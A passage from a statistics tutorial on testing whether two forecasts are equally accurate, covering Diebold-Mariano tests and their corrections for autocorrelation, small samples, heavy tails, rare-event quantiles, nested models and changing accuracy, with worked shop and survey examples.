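A constant mean is the condition most likely to fail in a long record. Suppose smoothing is better by 3 units for three years and then worse by 3 units for three years. The two forecasts are equally accurate on average, but the deviations from that average keep the same sign for years at a time. This appears as strong autocorrelation and makes the variance estimate too large. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) proves that when the mean varies like this, the usual test's size falls to zero in large samples and its power can fall too. The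 paper's remedy is to subtract a local average from the differentials, instead of the overall average, before estimating the long-run variance. A rejection then means that one forecast was better on average over the period, but that forecast may still have been worse for the last two years, which is what matters for next month's order.

Plotting the differentials in time order is an easy way to check for such shifts. Diebold also suggests looking at the autocorrelations and testing for trends and breaks. Heavy-tailed losses, strong dependence and nested models, where one model is a special case of the other, can also make the test's results misleading.

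### Why forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors

If the shop had to forecast three months ahead, January's error would reflect everything unexpected that happened in November, December and January. February's error would reflect surprises from December, January and February, so the two errors would have two months of surprises in common. The errors for January and March would have one month in common, and those for January and April would have none.

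Diebold and Lopez derive this from a general formula. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the part of month $t$'s sales that was unpredictable a month earlier, and let $b_i$ be the share of a surprise that still affects sales $i$ months later. The error of the best linear forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$e_{t+h}=\varepsilon_{t+h}+b_1\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+b_{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Two such $h$-step errors have surprises in common only if their dates are less than $h$ steps apart, so the autocorrelation stops after lag $h-1$. For a monthly random walk, where every surprise has a permanent effect, the correlation between three-step errors is 2/3 at one month apart, 1/3 at two months and zero beyond that.

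Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated the long-run variance by giving full weight to the first $h-1$ sample autocovariances and none to the rest:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac1n\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

For one-step-ahead forecasts, this is the sample variance. But real forecasts are seldom the best possible, and a simple benchmark is often far from it. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compared forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with a no-change forecast over 2007–2016. The formula includes no lags for forecasts this short, but the no-change forecast kept missing in the same direction, and the loss differential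 had autocorrelations of 0.67 and 0.30 at the first two lags. The test statistic was 2.83 without lags and 1.81 with several lags.

The differential can also be less autocorrelated than the horizon implies. Overlap affects both forecasts' errors, and Diebold and Lopez note that some of the resulting autocorrelation may disappear from the differential. Checking the differential's autocorrelations is therefore better than inferring them from the horizon. Triacca's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy of two Forecasts* suggests including lags up to about the cube root of $n$, regardless of the horizon.

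### Negative variance estimates

The formula can also produce a negative variance estimate. In the shop's twelve months, the sample variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 19.9 and the first autocovariance $\hat\gamma_1$ is −14.6, because the more accurate model alternated from month to month from April onwards. If these had been two-month-ahead forecasts, the estimate would be 19.9 − 2 × 14.6 = −9.3, and the test statistic couldn't be computed because it requires the square root of the estimate.

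This happens because the deviations from a sample mean add up to zero. If the forecaster included every available lag at full weight, $\hat\omega^2$ would be zero whatever the data. With fewer lags, it can be positive or negative.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. In simulations of six-step-ahead forecasts without autocorrelation, it was negative 42% of the time with 8 forecasts, 22% with 16, 8.5% with 32 and 1.7% with 64. For two-step-ahead forecasts, it was negative only 1.5% of the time with 16 forecasts. The paper cites published studies that used the test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more steps.

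Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always rejects the null hypothesis. With eight forecasts and a horizon of six, a test with a nominal size of 10% then rejected a true null 47% of the time. Counting negative estimates as non-rejections kept the test's size at or below about 16% in these simulations, but reduced its power somewhat.

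Weights that decline with the lag avoid the problem. The Bartlett estimate is

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac jM\right)\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $M$, the bandwidth, sets how many lags count. This can never be negative. With $M=2$, the shop's first autocovariance gets half weight, the estimate is 19.9 − 14.6 = 5.3, and the statistic is −0.75. But a positive estimate can still be a bad one. In the worst of the 2017 simulations, with 8 forecasts and strong autocorrelation, the Bartlett version with ordinary critical values also rejected a true null 47% of the time.

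### The small-sample correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the correction that most forecasters now use. The sample autocovariances measure deviations from $\bar d$, which comes from the same data, and this tends to make the estimated variance too small. The correction shrinks the statistic to compensate:

$$DM^*=\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}\;DM.$$

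The forecaster then compares $DM^*$ with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With twelve forecasts, the correction factor is 0.96 one step ahead and 0.79 three steps ahead, and the 5% critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.20. With 120 forecasts three steps ahead, the factor is 0.98 and the critical value is 1.98, so the correction has little effect.

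For one-step-ahead forecasts, the corrected test is exactly the ordinary t-test. The shop's statistic is −0.39 uncorrected and −0.37 corrected, and the p-value is 0.72, as before.

Diebold and Lopez also describe tests that are exact in small samples. The simplest is the sign test, which only counts how often each forecast had the lower loss. Smoothing had the lower loss in seven of the twelve months, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 77% of the time. The null hypothesis here is that the median loss differential is zero, rather than the mean. The sign test also requires independent differentials. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, one can split the record into $h$ series that each take every $h$-th forecast, and test each at the 5% level divided by $h$. The shop would have three series of four forecasts. Even if one forecast had the lower loss all four times, the two-sided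 p-value would be 0.125, so the test could never reject the null hypothesis.

The 1997 correction leaves two problems unsolved. It doesn't account for autocorrelation beyond lag $h-1$, and its t distribution allows for only about as much uncertainty as there is in a variance estimated from $n$ independent observations. A long-run variance estimated from $n$ correlated observations is usually much less certain.

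### Fixed-smoothing tests

The normal critical value of 1.96 comes from a theory in which the estimate $\hat\omega$ becomes exact as the record grows. This requires the bandwidth $M$ to grow while shrinking as a share of $n$. With 40 forecasts and a bandwidth of 9, $\hat\omega$ is still very noisy. When it is too small, the statistic is too large, so the test rejects too often.

Fixed-smoothing theory keeps that noise in the calculation. In the version that econometricians call fixed-b, the share $b=M/n$ stays the same as $n$ grows. The variance estimate then remains random however long the record, and the statistic has a limiting distribution with wider tails than the normal. For Bartlett weights, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is approximately

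$$q(b)=1.9600+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3.$$

At $b=0$ the critical value is the usual 1.96. A larger bandwidth captures more of the autocorrelation and raises the critical value, so the test has a more reliable size but less power.

Two other versions measure the long-run variance from slow movements in the differentials, since slow movements are what shift an average. One of them multiplies the differentials by $B$ cosine waves, the slowest of which makes half a cycle over the record:

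$$\hat\lambda_j=\sqrt{\frac2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi j\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}\right],\qquad \hat\omega^2=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\hat\lambda_j^2.$$

Each $\hat\lambda_j$ acts like an independent observation with variance $\omega^2$, so the statistic approximately follows a t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The other estimator uses the periodogram, which splits a series' variation into cycles of different lengths, and averages it over the $m$ slowest cycles. Each cycle has a sine part and a cosine part, so there are $2m$ degrees of freedom.

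Coroneo and Iacone show that the theory also covers forecasts from models with coefficients estimated on a limited window of data, so it doesn't require the unrealistic assumption that the coefficients are known.

### Forty quarters of professional forecasts

*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), a paper that introduces an R package of the same name, uses these tests to compare two forecasts of current-quarter US output growth over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. One is from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other is a no-change forecast. The tests use squared loss, and a positive statistic means that the survey was more accurate.

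The package's default bandwidths determine the fixed-smoothing critical values. For the Bartlett version, $M$ is $1.3\sqrt{40}=8.2$, rounded up to 9. Then $b=9/40=0.225$, and

$$q(0.225)=1.9600+0.6681+0.0211-0.0061=2.64.$$

For the cosine version, $B$ is $0.4\times40^{2/3}=4.7$, rounded down to 4, and the critical value of a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78. For the periodogram version, $m$ is $40^{1/3}=3.4$, rounded down to 3, which gives 6 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.45.

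The last column below converts each result into a 95% confidence interval, expressed as a multiple of the measured difference in mean squared error.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Bartlett, small bandwidth, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes | 0.1 to 1.9 |
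| Bartlett, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1.83 | 2.78 | No | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Periodogram | 1.98 | 2.45 | No | −0.2 to 2.2 |

The two Bartlett statistics are almost the same, 2.24 and 2.26, but the tests disagree because their critical values differ. The small bandwidth is 4, which is 0.1 of the record. The fixed-b critical value for that share is 2.26, so the 2.24 would not have been significant under fixed-b either. The cosine test has an estimated standard error about 50% larger than the original test's, and a higher critical value.

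Shin and Schor suspect that the standard tests rejected because of their distorted size, and recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing tests when the two kinds disagree. That is a sensible rule for testing at 5%, but it doesn't show that the survey was no better than assuming no change, since the fixed-b and periodogram tests would both reject at the 10% level. Coroneo and Iacone also ran the comparison on all 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, and their two fixed-smoothing statistics were 4.47 and 5.21, far beyond any of these critical values. The survey's advantage may have shrunk in the last decade, which included the financial crisis, but that decade is also a small sample of 40 volatile quarters.

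The package can repeat the fixed-b test over a range of bandwidths. For output growth, the test rejects only when $M$ is 1, 2 or 3. For unemployment four quarters ahead in 1987–1996, also with 40 quarters, it rejects at every bandwidth tried, so the result doesn't depend on which of them is chosen. A forecaster who runs this check should show the whole range, because picking a bandwidth after seeing which ones reject would bring back the false rejections that the method is meant to prevent.

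### Size and power in simulations

Shin and Schor also simulated forecasts whose true accuracy they knew. One forecast was always zero and the other was the average of recent observations. To measure size, they set up the data so that both had the same expected squared loss, and counted how often each test rejected at the 5% level in 5,000 repetitions. To measure power, they shortened the averaging window to 25 observations, which made the two forecasts unequal in accuracy. They also reset every test's critical value so that it rejected a true null exactly 5% of the time, because a test that rejects true nulls too often would otherwise seem powerful.

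The results below are percentages averaged over several designs in which the autocorrelation of the loss differential could extend far beyond the forecast horizon.

| Test | Size, 75 forecasts, 1 step | Size, 75 forecasts, 3 steps | Size, 75 forecasts, 12 steps | Power, 75 forecasts, 1 step | Power, 1,000 forecasts, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 75.1 |
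| With the 1997 correction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 75.1 |
| Bartlett, small bandwidth, normal critical value | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 76.6 |
| Bartlett, large bandwidth, normal critical value | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 80.6 |
| Bartlett, large bandwidth, fixed-b | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 80.6 |
| Cosine | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 81.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value. Including more lags while keeping 1.96 gives about twice as many false alarms as it should, and the larger critical value brings the rate back to around 5%. After adjusting for size, the fixed-smoothing tests are at least as powerful as the original test for one-step-ahead forecasts, so in these designs improving the size sacrifices little power. But every test in the table has low power. With 75 forecasts, almost nineteen years of quarterly data, even the best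 test fails to detect the difference about seven times in eight.

Fixed-smoothing tests don't always have the most accurate size. In a second set of simulations, the autocorrelation stopped at lag $h-1$, as the original formula assumes. With 1,000 forecasts three steps ahead, the corrected test had a size of 5.2%, against 6.7% for fixed-b and 6.3% for the cosine version. But with only 75 forecasts twelve steps ahead, the original test rejected 15.5% of true nulls, even though its assumption about the lags was correct.

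For one-step-ahead forecasts without autocorrelation, Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected test. In their 2017 simulations with 16 forecasts, it detected a large difference 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the periodogram version. For longer horizons they prefer the periodogram version, whose false-positive rate stayed near the intended 10% in most settings. With 8 forecasts six steps ahead and strong autocorrelation, that rate still reached 24% at the cube-root bandwidth. A smaller bandwidth lowered it to 10% but left the test with little power.

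Differentials can be autocorrelated even at a one-step horizon, as the unemployment forecasts showed. Coroneo and Iacone simulated one-step forecasts of a series whose disturbances had an autocorrelation of 0.8. With 120 forecasts, the standard test with no lags rejected a true null 13% of the time instead of 5%, while the fixed-smoothing tests rejected it at the correct rate. So the corrected test is a good default for one-step forecasts whose differentials show no autocorrelation, and a fixed-smoothing test is safer otherwise.

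### What to report

Besides any p-value, a useful report gives the mean loss differential, a confidence interval, the method for estimating the variance and the number of forecasts. The interval is

$$\bar d\pm c\,\frac{\hat\omega}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is the critical value that belongs to the chosen variance estimate. The shop could write that over 12 one-month-ahead forecasts, smoothing's mean absolute error was 0.5 units lower than the regression's, with a 95% interval from 3.5 lower to 2.5 higher. It would add that it used the sample variance without lags and a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom.

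With Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of 2, the fixed-b critical value for twelve forecasts is 2.46, and the interval runs from 2.1 lower to 1.1 higher. This interval is narrower than the other one because the alternating months reduce the estimated long-run variance, but an autocovariance estimated from twelve months is very uncertain. Both intervals include zero, but they differ enough that a reader needs to know the method to interpret either one. The shop should choose a method before it sees the results.

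The report should also state the loss, the horizon, the benchmark and, for economic data, the version of the outcome. Shin and Schor reproduce an evaluation of the survey's current-quarter output forecasts for 1985–2007. When the forecasts were compared with the first official figures, the survey's RMSE was 81% of the RMSE of a model that uses only past output growth (p = 0.020). When they were compared with the figures published a quarter later, it was 88% (p = 0.070).

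## When the test of two forecasts gives wrong answers

Fixed-smoothing tests help when the standard error is hard to estimate. They still assume that the average loss differential converges as the record grows, much as an average of independent draws would. In some records it doesn't, and the p-value can then be too small or too large. A plot of the differentials usually gives some warning, as does knowing how the forecaster produced the forecasts.

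### Differentials that wander

Suppose the differential has an autocorrelation of $\rho$ at lag one that fades geometrically at longer lags. Its long-run variance is then $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times its ordinary variance, so $n$ forecasts carry as much information about the mean as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. For 100 forecasts, that is about 33 independent ones at $\rho=0.5$, five at 0.9 and only one at 0.98. When autocorrelation is that high, the differential may stay on one side of zero for the whole record even if the forecasts are equally accurate. It also varies little around its average over the record, so the test can find a significant difference where none exists.

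Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated an outcome made up of a constant, a predictor and noise. One forecast used only the predictor. The other used only the constant, so its errors inherited the predictor's autocorrelation. They chose the constant so that either the two forecasts were equally accurate or the first had an expected squared loss lower by 1. The table gives rejection rates for the periodogram version of the test at the 5% level, with 100 forecasts and fixed-smoothing critical values.

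| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Rejections, equally accurate forecasts | Rejections, first forecast better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 75.8% |
| 0.75 | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| 0.85 | 10.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 25.5% | 21.3% |
| 0.99 | 59.7% | 59.3% |

At 0.85, the test rejected more often when the forecasts were equally accurate than when one was better. Above 0.85, nearly all the rejections in the last column are correct only by chance. Part of the loss of power comes from the design, because the losses also become more variable as the predictor's autocorrelation rises, while the difference to be detected stays at 1.

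Simple benchmarks often produce strongly autocorrelated loss differentials. Coroneo and Iacone compared an autoregressive model of euro-area inflation with a benchmark that always predicts 2%, the inflation target, over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.14 and the benchmark's was 1.42. But inflation stayed away from 2% for long stretches, and the loss differential had a first autocorrelation of 0.86. With the two slowest cycles, the periodogram test gave a statistic of 2.14, below its critical value of 2.78. With three, the statistic was 2.56, just above the critical value of 2.45. The test rejected comfortably with twelve cycles, but using that many produces the most false rejections under strong dependence. Persistent errors can therefore make a bad benchmark harder to beat in a test than a good one.

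The warning sign is autocorrelation that stays high over several lags. Coroneo and Iacone also suggest a unit-root test on the differential, whose null hypothesis is that the series wanders without returning to a fixed mean. The test did not reject that hypothesis for the inflation forecasts. Unit-root tests have little power in short records too, so this result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the differential has no fixed mean. Using only a few slow cycles, or a large Bartlett bandwidth, limits the false rejections, but the forecaster needs a longer record to get the missing information.

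### A few enormous losses

The test can also fail when the differential has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The tail index is the number $\kappa$ for which the chance of a value beyond $x$ falls like $x^{-\kappa}$ for large $x$. The variance is finite when $\kappa$ is above 2, and the mean is finite when it is above 1. Squaring halves the index, so forecast errors with $\kappa=3$ have a finite variance, but their squared losses have $\kappa=1.5$ and an infinite variance. When the variance is infinite, a handful of differentials can dominate the sum however long the record is, and the average never becomes approximately normal.

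Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) found in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that how much extreme values distort the test depends on whether they fall mostly on one side. Every test had a nominal size of 5%. When extreme values were equally likely on both sides, the standard test's false-rejection rate stayed between 3% and 8%. The next table covers the case where nine in ten extreme values fell on the same side.

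| Tail index | Standard test, 1,000 forecasts | Standard test, 100,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 1,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The false-rejection rate reaches 70% only when the tail index is barely above 1, but at 1.5 the standard test still rejects a true null more than three times as often as it should. More data hardly help, because the true mean includes very rare, very large losses and most records contain too few of them. The average in those records therefore falls to one side of the true mean, and the measured spread is too small.

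Subsampling takes the critical values from the record itself. The forecaster computes

$$T_n=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t^2}}$$

for the whole record, and then the same ratio for every run of $b$ consecutive forecasts, with $b$ about $1.5\sqrt n$. A 5% test rejects equal accuracy when $T_n$ lies outside the range from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of these block values. The blocks share the record's tails, skewness and autocorrelation, so the method needs no estimate of the long-run variance or the tail index. It has power because, when one forecast really is better, the ratio grows with the length of the data and $T_n$ eventually leaves the range of the block values.

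Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the won–dollar exchange rate, over 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Three methods took the quantile from a moving window of the last 125, 250 or 500 days, and the others modelled how volatility changes. By the standard test, one of the volatility models was significantly more accurate than each of the other nine methods. With subsampling, its advantage over the three moving-window methods was no longer significant. Against the 500-day window, $T_n$ was 5.23 and the block values ranged from −2.09 to 6.29. The loss differentials had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the moving window had the larger loss in 86% of the extreme ones.

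This does not make the moving window as good as the volatility model. Its worst losses were larger, and even 26 years of daily data are not enough to be sure how much these losses add to the average.

A forecaster can spot the problem by plotting the differentials and checking whether the largest 1% mostly have the same sign. Frederiksen and colleagues consider it possible for squared errors in volatility forecasts to have a tail index below 1. In that case the expected loss does not exist, and comparing average losses makes little sense. A loss that grows more slowly, such as the absolute error, may still have a mean.

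### Forecasts of rare events

Tests of extreme quantile forecasts can give wrong answers even when losses are bounded. Suppose two models forecast the 99% quantile of a product's monthly sales, one at 200 units every month and the other at 220. In any month with sales of 200 or less, the lower forecast has the smaller quantile loss, by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. In a month with sales above 220, it has the larger loss, by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which cancels out its advantage from 99 months with sales of 200 or less.

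If sales exceed 220 in 2% of months and never fall between the two forecasts, the higher forecast is better by 0.2 a month on average. But there is a 62% chance that two years of data contain no month above 220. The lower forecast is then better by the same margin in all 24 months, so the differential has zero variance and the test statistic is infinite in favour of the worse forecast.

Coelho (2026) concludes in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the effective sample size is the number of misses, or outcomes beyond a forecast. On every other date, the forecasts alone determine the loss differential. A comparison of 99% prediction intervals therefore needs about ten times as many dates as a comparison of 90% intervals.

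Coelho simulated a narrow and a wide interval forecast with the same expected loss. A two-sided 5% test should favour each 2.5% of the time. With 250 dates and 99% intervals, it favoured the narrow one 12.0% of the time when outcomes were normally distributed and 18.6% when they had heavier tails. It favoured the wide one at most 0.3% of the time. The narrow interval had about seven expected misses with normal outcomes and four with heavier tails. The test favoured the narrow interval more than 5% of the time, over double the correct rate, in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses and in some heavy-tailed designs with up to 63.

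The usual small-sample corrections barely helped. The 1997 correction lowered the rate from 18.6% to 18.4%, and a fixed-smoothing test lowered it to 17.4%. Both adjust for uncertainty in the variance, but the problem here is skewness. Many small differentials favour the narrow interval, and a few huge ones favour the wide one.

A bootstrap-t test allows for that skewness. The forecaster draws dates from the record with replacement, recomputes the statistic centred on the record's average, and repeats this hundreds of times. The quantiles of the results replace ±1.96. This lowered the 18.6% rate to 6.4% and kept the rate at or below 3.6% in all the other designs. If the differentials are autocorrelated, the forecaster should draw blocks of consecutive dates instead of single ones. The bootstrap only resamples dates in the record, so it cannot account for misses if the record contains none.

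Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, had already found significant results in the wrong direction in simulated forecasts of 1% and 2.5% quantiles, with up to two years of daily data. Coelho looked for them in real data, using six risk models for seven stock indices. The models forecast the 2.5% quantile of daily returns and the expected shortfall, which is the average return on days when the return is below that quantile. In a typical 250-day window, the return fell below at least one of two competing forecasts on nine days. Of the significant results, 73% favoured the less cautious model. The ranking over all the other days contradicted 18.4% of these, compared with only 6.9% of the results that favoured the more cautious model. The difference between these two rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points.

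For expected shortfall, Coelho proves that data alone can show that the less cautious forecast is worse, but never that it is better. A large enough loss, too rare to have appeared yet, could always reverse the ranking. Rewarding the less cautious forecast therefore requires assuming some limit on how large losses can get.

### When one model contains the other

The shop might want to know whether weather data improve its regression. The regression without weather is nested in the one with weather, because it is the same model with the weather coefficients set to zero. If weather has no effect, both models would give identical forecasts if their coefficients were known exactly. The loss differential would then be zero every month and have no variance, so the theory behind the normal critical values does not apply.

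The shop has to estimate the coefficients, which matters even for models that are not nested. In 1996 Kenneth West showed how to allow for this when testing whether two models would be equally accurate with their true coefficients. A coefficient estimated from $R$ observations has an error of order $1/\sqrt R$, which can push many differentials in the same direction. The average of $n$ differentials has a standard error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the estimation error is negligible when $n$ is much smaller than $R$. Otherwise the variance may need an extra term. The correction requires knowing the model, the estimation method and the fitting data. It also fails for nested models, because it depends on the differentials varying even when the coefficients are exact.

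With nested models, estimation also biases the comparison against the larger one. Let $e_1$ be the small model's error and $e_2$ the large model's. Since $e_2=e_1-(\hat y_2-\hat y_1)$,

$$e_1^2-e_2^2=2e_1(\hat y_2-\hat y_1)-(\hat y_2-\hat y_1)^2.$$

If the extra inputs are useless, the small model's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, and the first term averages zero. The second term is always negative or zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, therefore expect the larger model to have the higher mean squared error under the null hypothesis, because it adds noise by estimating coefficients that are really zero. Their adjustment, which many forecasters cite by its 2007 journal version, removes that noise:

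$$f_t=e_{1,t}^2-\left[e_{2,t}^2-(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\right].$$

The forecaster divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because the larger model cannot be less accurate than the smaller one when both use the true coefficients.

Suppose that over 100 one-month-ahead forecasts, the small regression has a mean squared error of 100 and the one with weather has 104. The squared gap between their forecasts averages 25. The raw difference is 4 in favour of the small model, but the adjusted difference is 100 − (104 − 25) = 21 in favour of the large one. With a standard error of 10, the statistic is 2.1, so the test rejects the hypothesis that weather is useless.

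The shop should probably still forecast without weather for now. The significant Clark–West result shows that weather carries information about sales, but it isn't a reason to use the larger model. The shop has too little data to estimate the effect of weather well, and the larger model's actual forecasts were worse.

The normal critical value, 1.645, is an approximation. In 2001, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the correct large-sample distributions for several nested comparisons, and these are not normal in general. Clark and West used those results to argue that using 1.645 makes the test reject a true null slightly less often than intended.

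### Putting estimation error into the null hypothesis

Estimation error matters if the shop wants to know which forecasts are better with the data it has. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) therefore compares complete forecasting methods, including the estimation procedure and the amount of data it uses. In the weather example, the null hypothesis is that including weather improves the forecasts exactly as much as the noise from estimating its effect worsens them.

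Giacomini and White limit how much data each method uses for estimation, for instance by always fitting to the latest 48 months. The estimation noise then never disappears, so the forecasts of nested models stay different and the loss differential keeps a positive variance. For a test of average accuracy, their statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's.

They also ask whether current information can predict which forecast will do better next time. The null hypothesis becomes

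$$E(d_{t+1}\mid \text{information at } t)=0.$$

To test it one step ahead, the forecaster picks $q$ variables known at time $t$, puts them in a vector $h_t$, and forms $Z_{t+1}=h_t d_{t+1}$. Under the null hypothesis every element of $Z$ has mean zero, and

$$n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z\;\to\;\chi^2_q,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}'.$$

The shop's twelve differentials alternated in sign for most of the year, so last month's differential might help predict the next one. With a constant and last month's differential in $h_t$, the eleven usable months give a statistic of 5.4, below the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two variables. The p-value is 0.07, compared with 0.72 for the test of average accuracy. If the pattern were real, the shop could switch each month to the model that had just done worse. But eleven months are too few to trust the chi-squared approximation, and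 the p-value is too small because the shop chose the variable after noticing the alternation.

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, argues that the test of average accuracy can fail completely. In his counterexample, the null hypothesis is true, but the test statistic grows without limit as the record gets longer.

This can happen when a forecaster estimates a model once and never refits it. Suppose an outcome has mean 2 and standard deviation 10. One forecast is always zero, so its expected squared loss is 100 + 4 = 104. The other is the average of 25 early observations, which has a variance of 100/25 = 4, so before those observations are seen, its expected squared loss is also 104. If they happen to average 5, the second forecast's expected squared loss from then on is 100 + 9 = 109. Evidence that it is worse then accumulates with each new month, even though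 the two forecasts are equally accurate on average across all possible early samples.

The rejection is useful to someone who will keep using the frozen forecast, because that forecast is worse, but the rejection isn't evidence about the method that produced it. Refitting on a moving window prevents this particular failure, because chance patterns in the early data drop out of the estimates.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the conditional null cannot hold when the forecaster estimates the models on a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs an example in which it does hold, but stresses how unlikely that is. The coefficients change with every refit, and the two expected losses would have to stay equal each time. A rejection in a long record is therefore not very surprising, and it is more useful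 to check whether the predicted differences are large enough to make switching between the forecasts worthwhile.

### Accuracy that changes over time

When the forecasts' relative accuracy changes during the record, whether a test should reject equal accuracy depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Harvey and colleagues' local-average test checks only whether the forecasts were equally accurate on average. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is that expected losses are equal at every date, although their test of average accuracy is designed to detect a difference in the overall average.

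The fluctuation test, which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi introduced in 2010, looks for a difference at any time. It moves a window of $m$ forecasts through the record and takes the largest standardised average:

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sqrt m\,\left|\bar d_{t,m}\right|}{\hat\omega},$$

where $\bar d_{t,m}$ is the average differential in the window that ends at $t$. The critical value has to be larger than 1.96 because the test picks the most extreme of many windows. In its original theory, the window is a fixed fraction of the record, so a short episode can get lost among ordinary months.

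Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, let the window shrink as a fraction of the record as the record grows, and derive new critical values for the maximum. This helps detect a brief period in which one forecast was much better. It also protects the test from estimation error in forecasts whose models are secret, as most commercial and survey forecasts are. The error in the coefficients is small relative to the noise in a short window, for the same reason that West could ignore it when $n$ was much smaller than $R$. Someone comparing the forecasts therefore doesn't need to know how the models were estimated. Another version allows volatility to change, which matters because a turbulent period can produce a large window average by chance.

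Demetrescu and colleagues applied the new test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the survey beat autoregressive and no-change forecasts mainly during recessions, which tend to be short. In calmer times, it was about as accurate as those forecasts. A test of the overall average can easily miss that pattern. However, the ordinary test is probably more powerful when a small advantage lasts throughout the record, because it uses all the data at once. Nested models probably still need Clark and West's adjustment, since the new test also divides by a long-run variance that would be zero if the models used the true coefficients.

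Changing accuracy and strong autocorrelation can look the same in a short record, but their remedies conflict. Subtracting a local average is right if the slow swings reflect real changes in relative accuracy, but if they are chance, it removes variation that belongs in the standard error and leads to false rejections. Treating the swings as chance is safer when the forecaster has no outside reason, such as a recession or a new competitor, to think that relative accuracy changed.

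### Which test to use

| What the forecaster sees or knows | What goes wrong | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelations of the differential stay high over many lags | Low power, then false rejections | A fixed-smoothing test with few cycles or a large bandwidth, and a longer record if possible |
| A few huge differentials, mostly with the same sign | Normal critical values fail at any sample size | Subsampling |
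| Extreme quantiles or intervals with fewer than about 25 misses, or about 60 with heavy tails | False rejections favour the less cautious forecast | A bootstrap-t test, reported with the number of misses |
| One model contains the other, and the question is whether the extra inputs carry information | Estimation noise counts against the larger model | The Clark–West adjustment, one-sided |
| The question is which method forecasts better with limited data | Tests about true coefficients answer a different question | Giacomini and White's test, with refitting on a moving window |
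| Something known today may predict which forecast will do better | The overall average hides the pattern | The conditional test, with variables chosen in advance |
| The forecaster estimated the coefficients once and froze them | The result depends on one estimation sample | The ordinary test, read as a comparison of those fitted models only |
| Relative accuracy shifts, and the question is about the average | The standard error is too large | The test with local averages |
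| One forecast may have been better only briefly, or the models are secret | The average hides the episode, and estimation error is unknown | The 2026 robust test |

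## Comparing all the candidates at once

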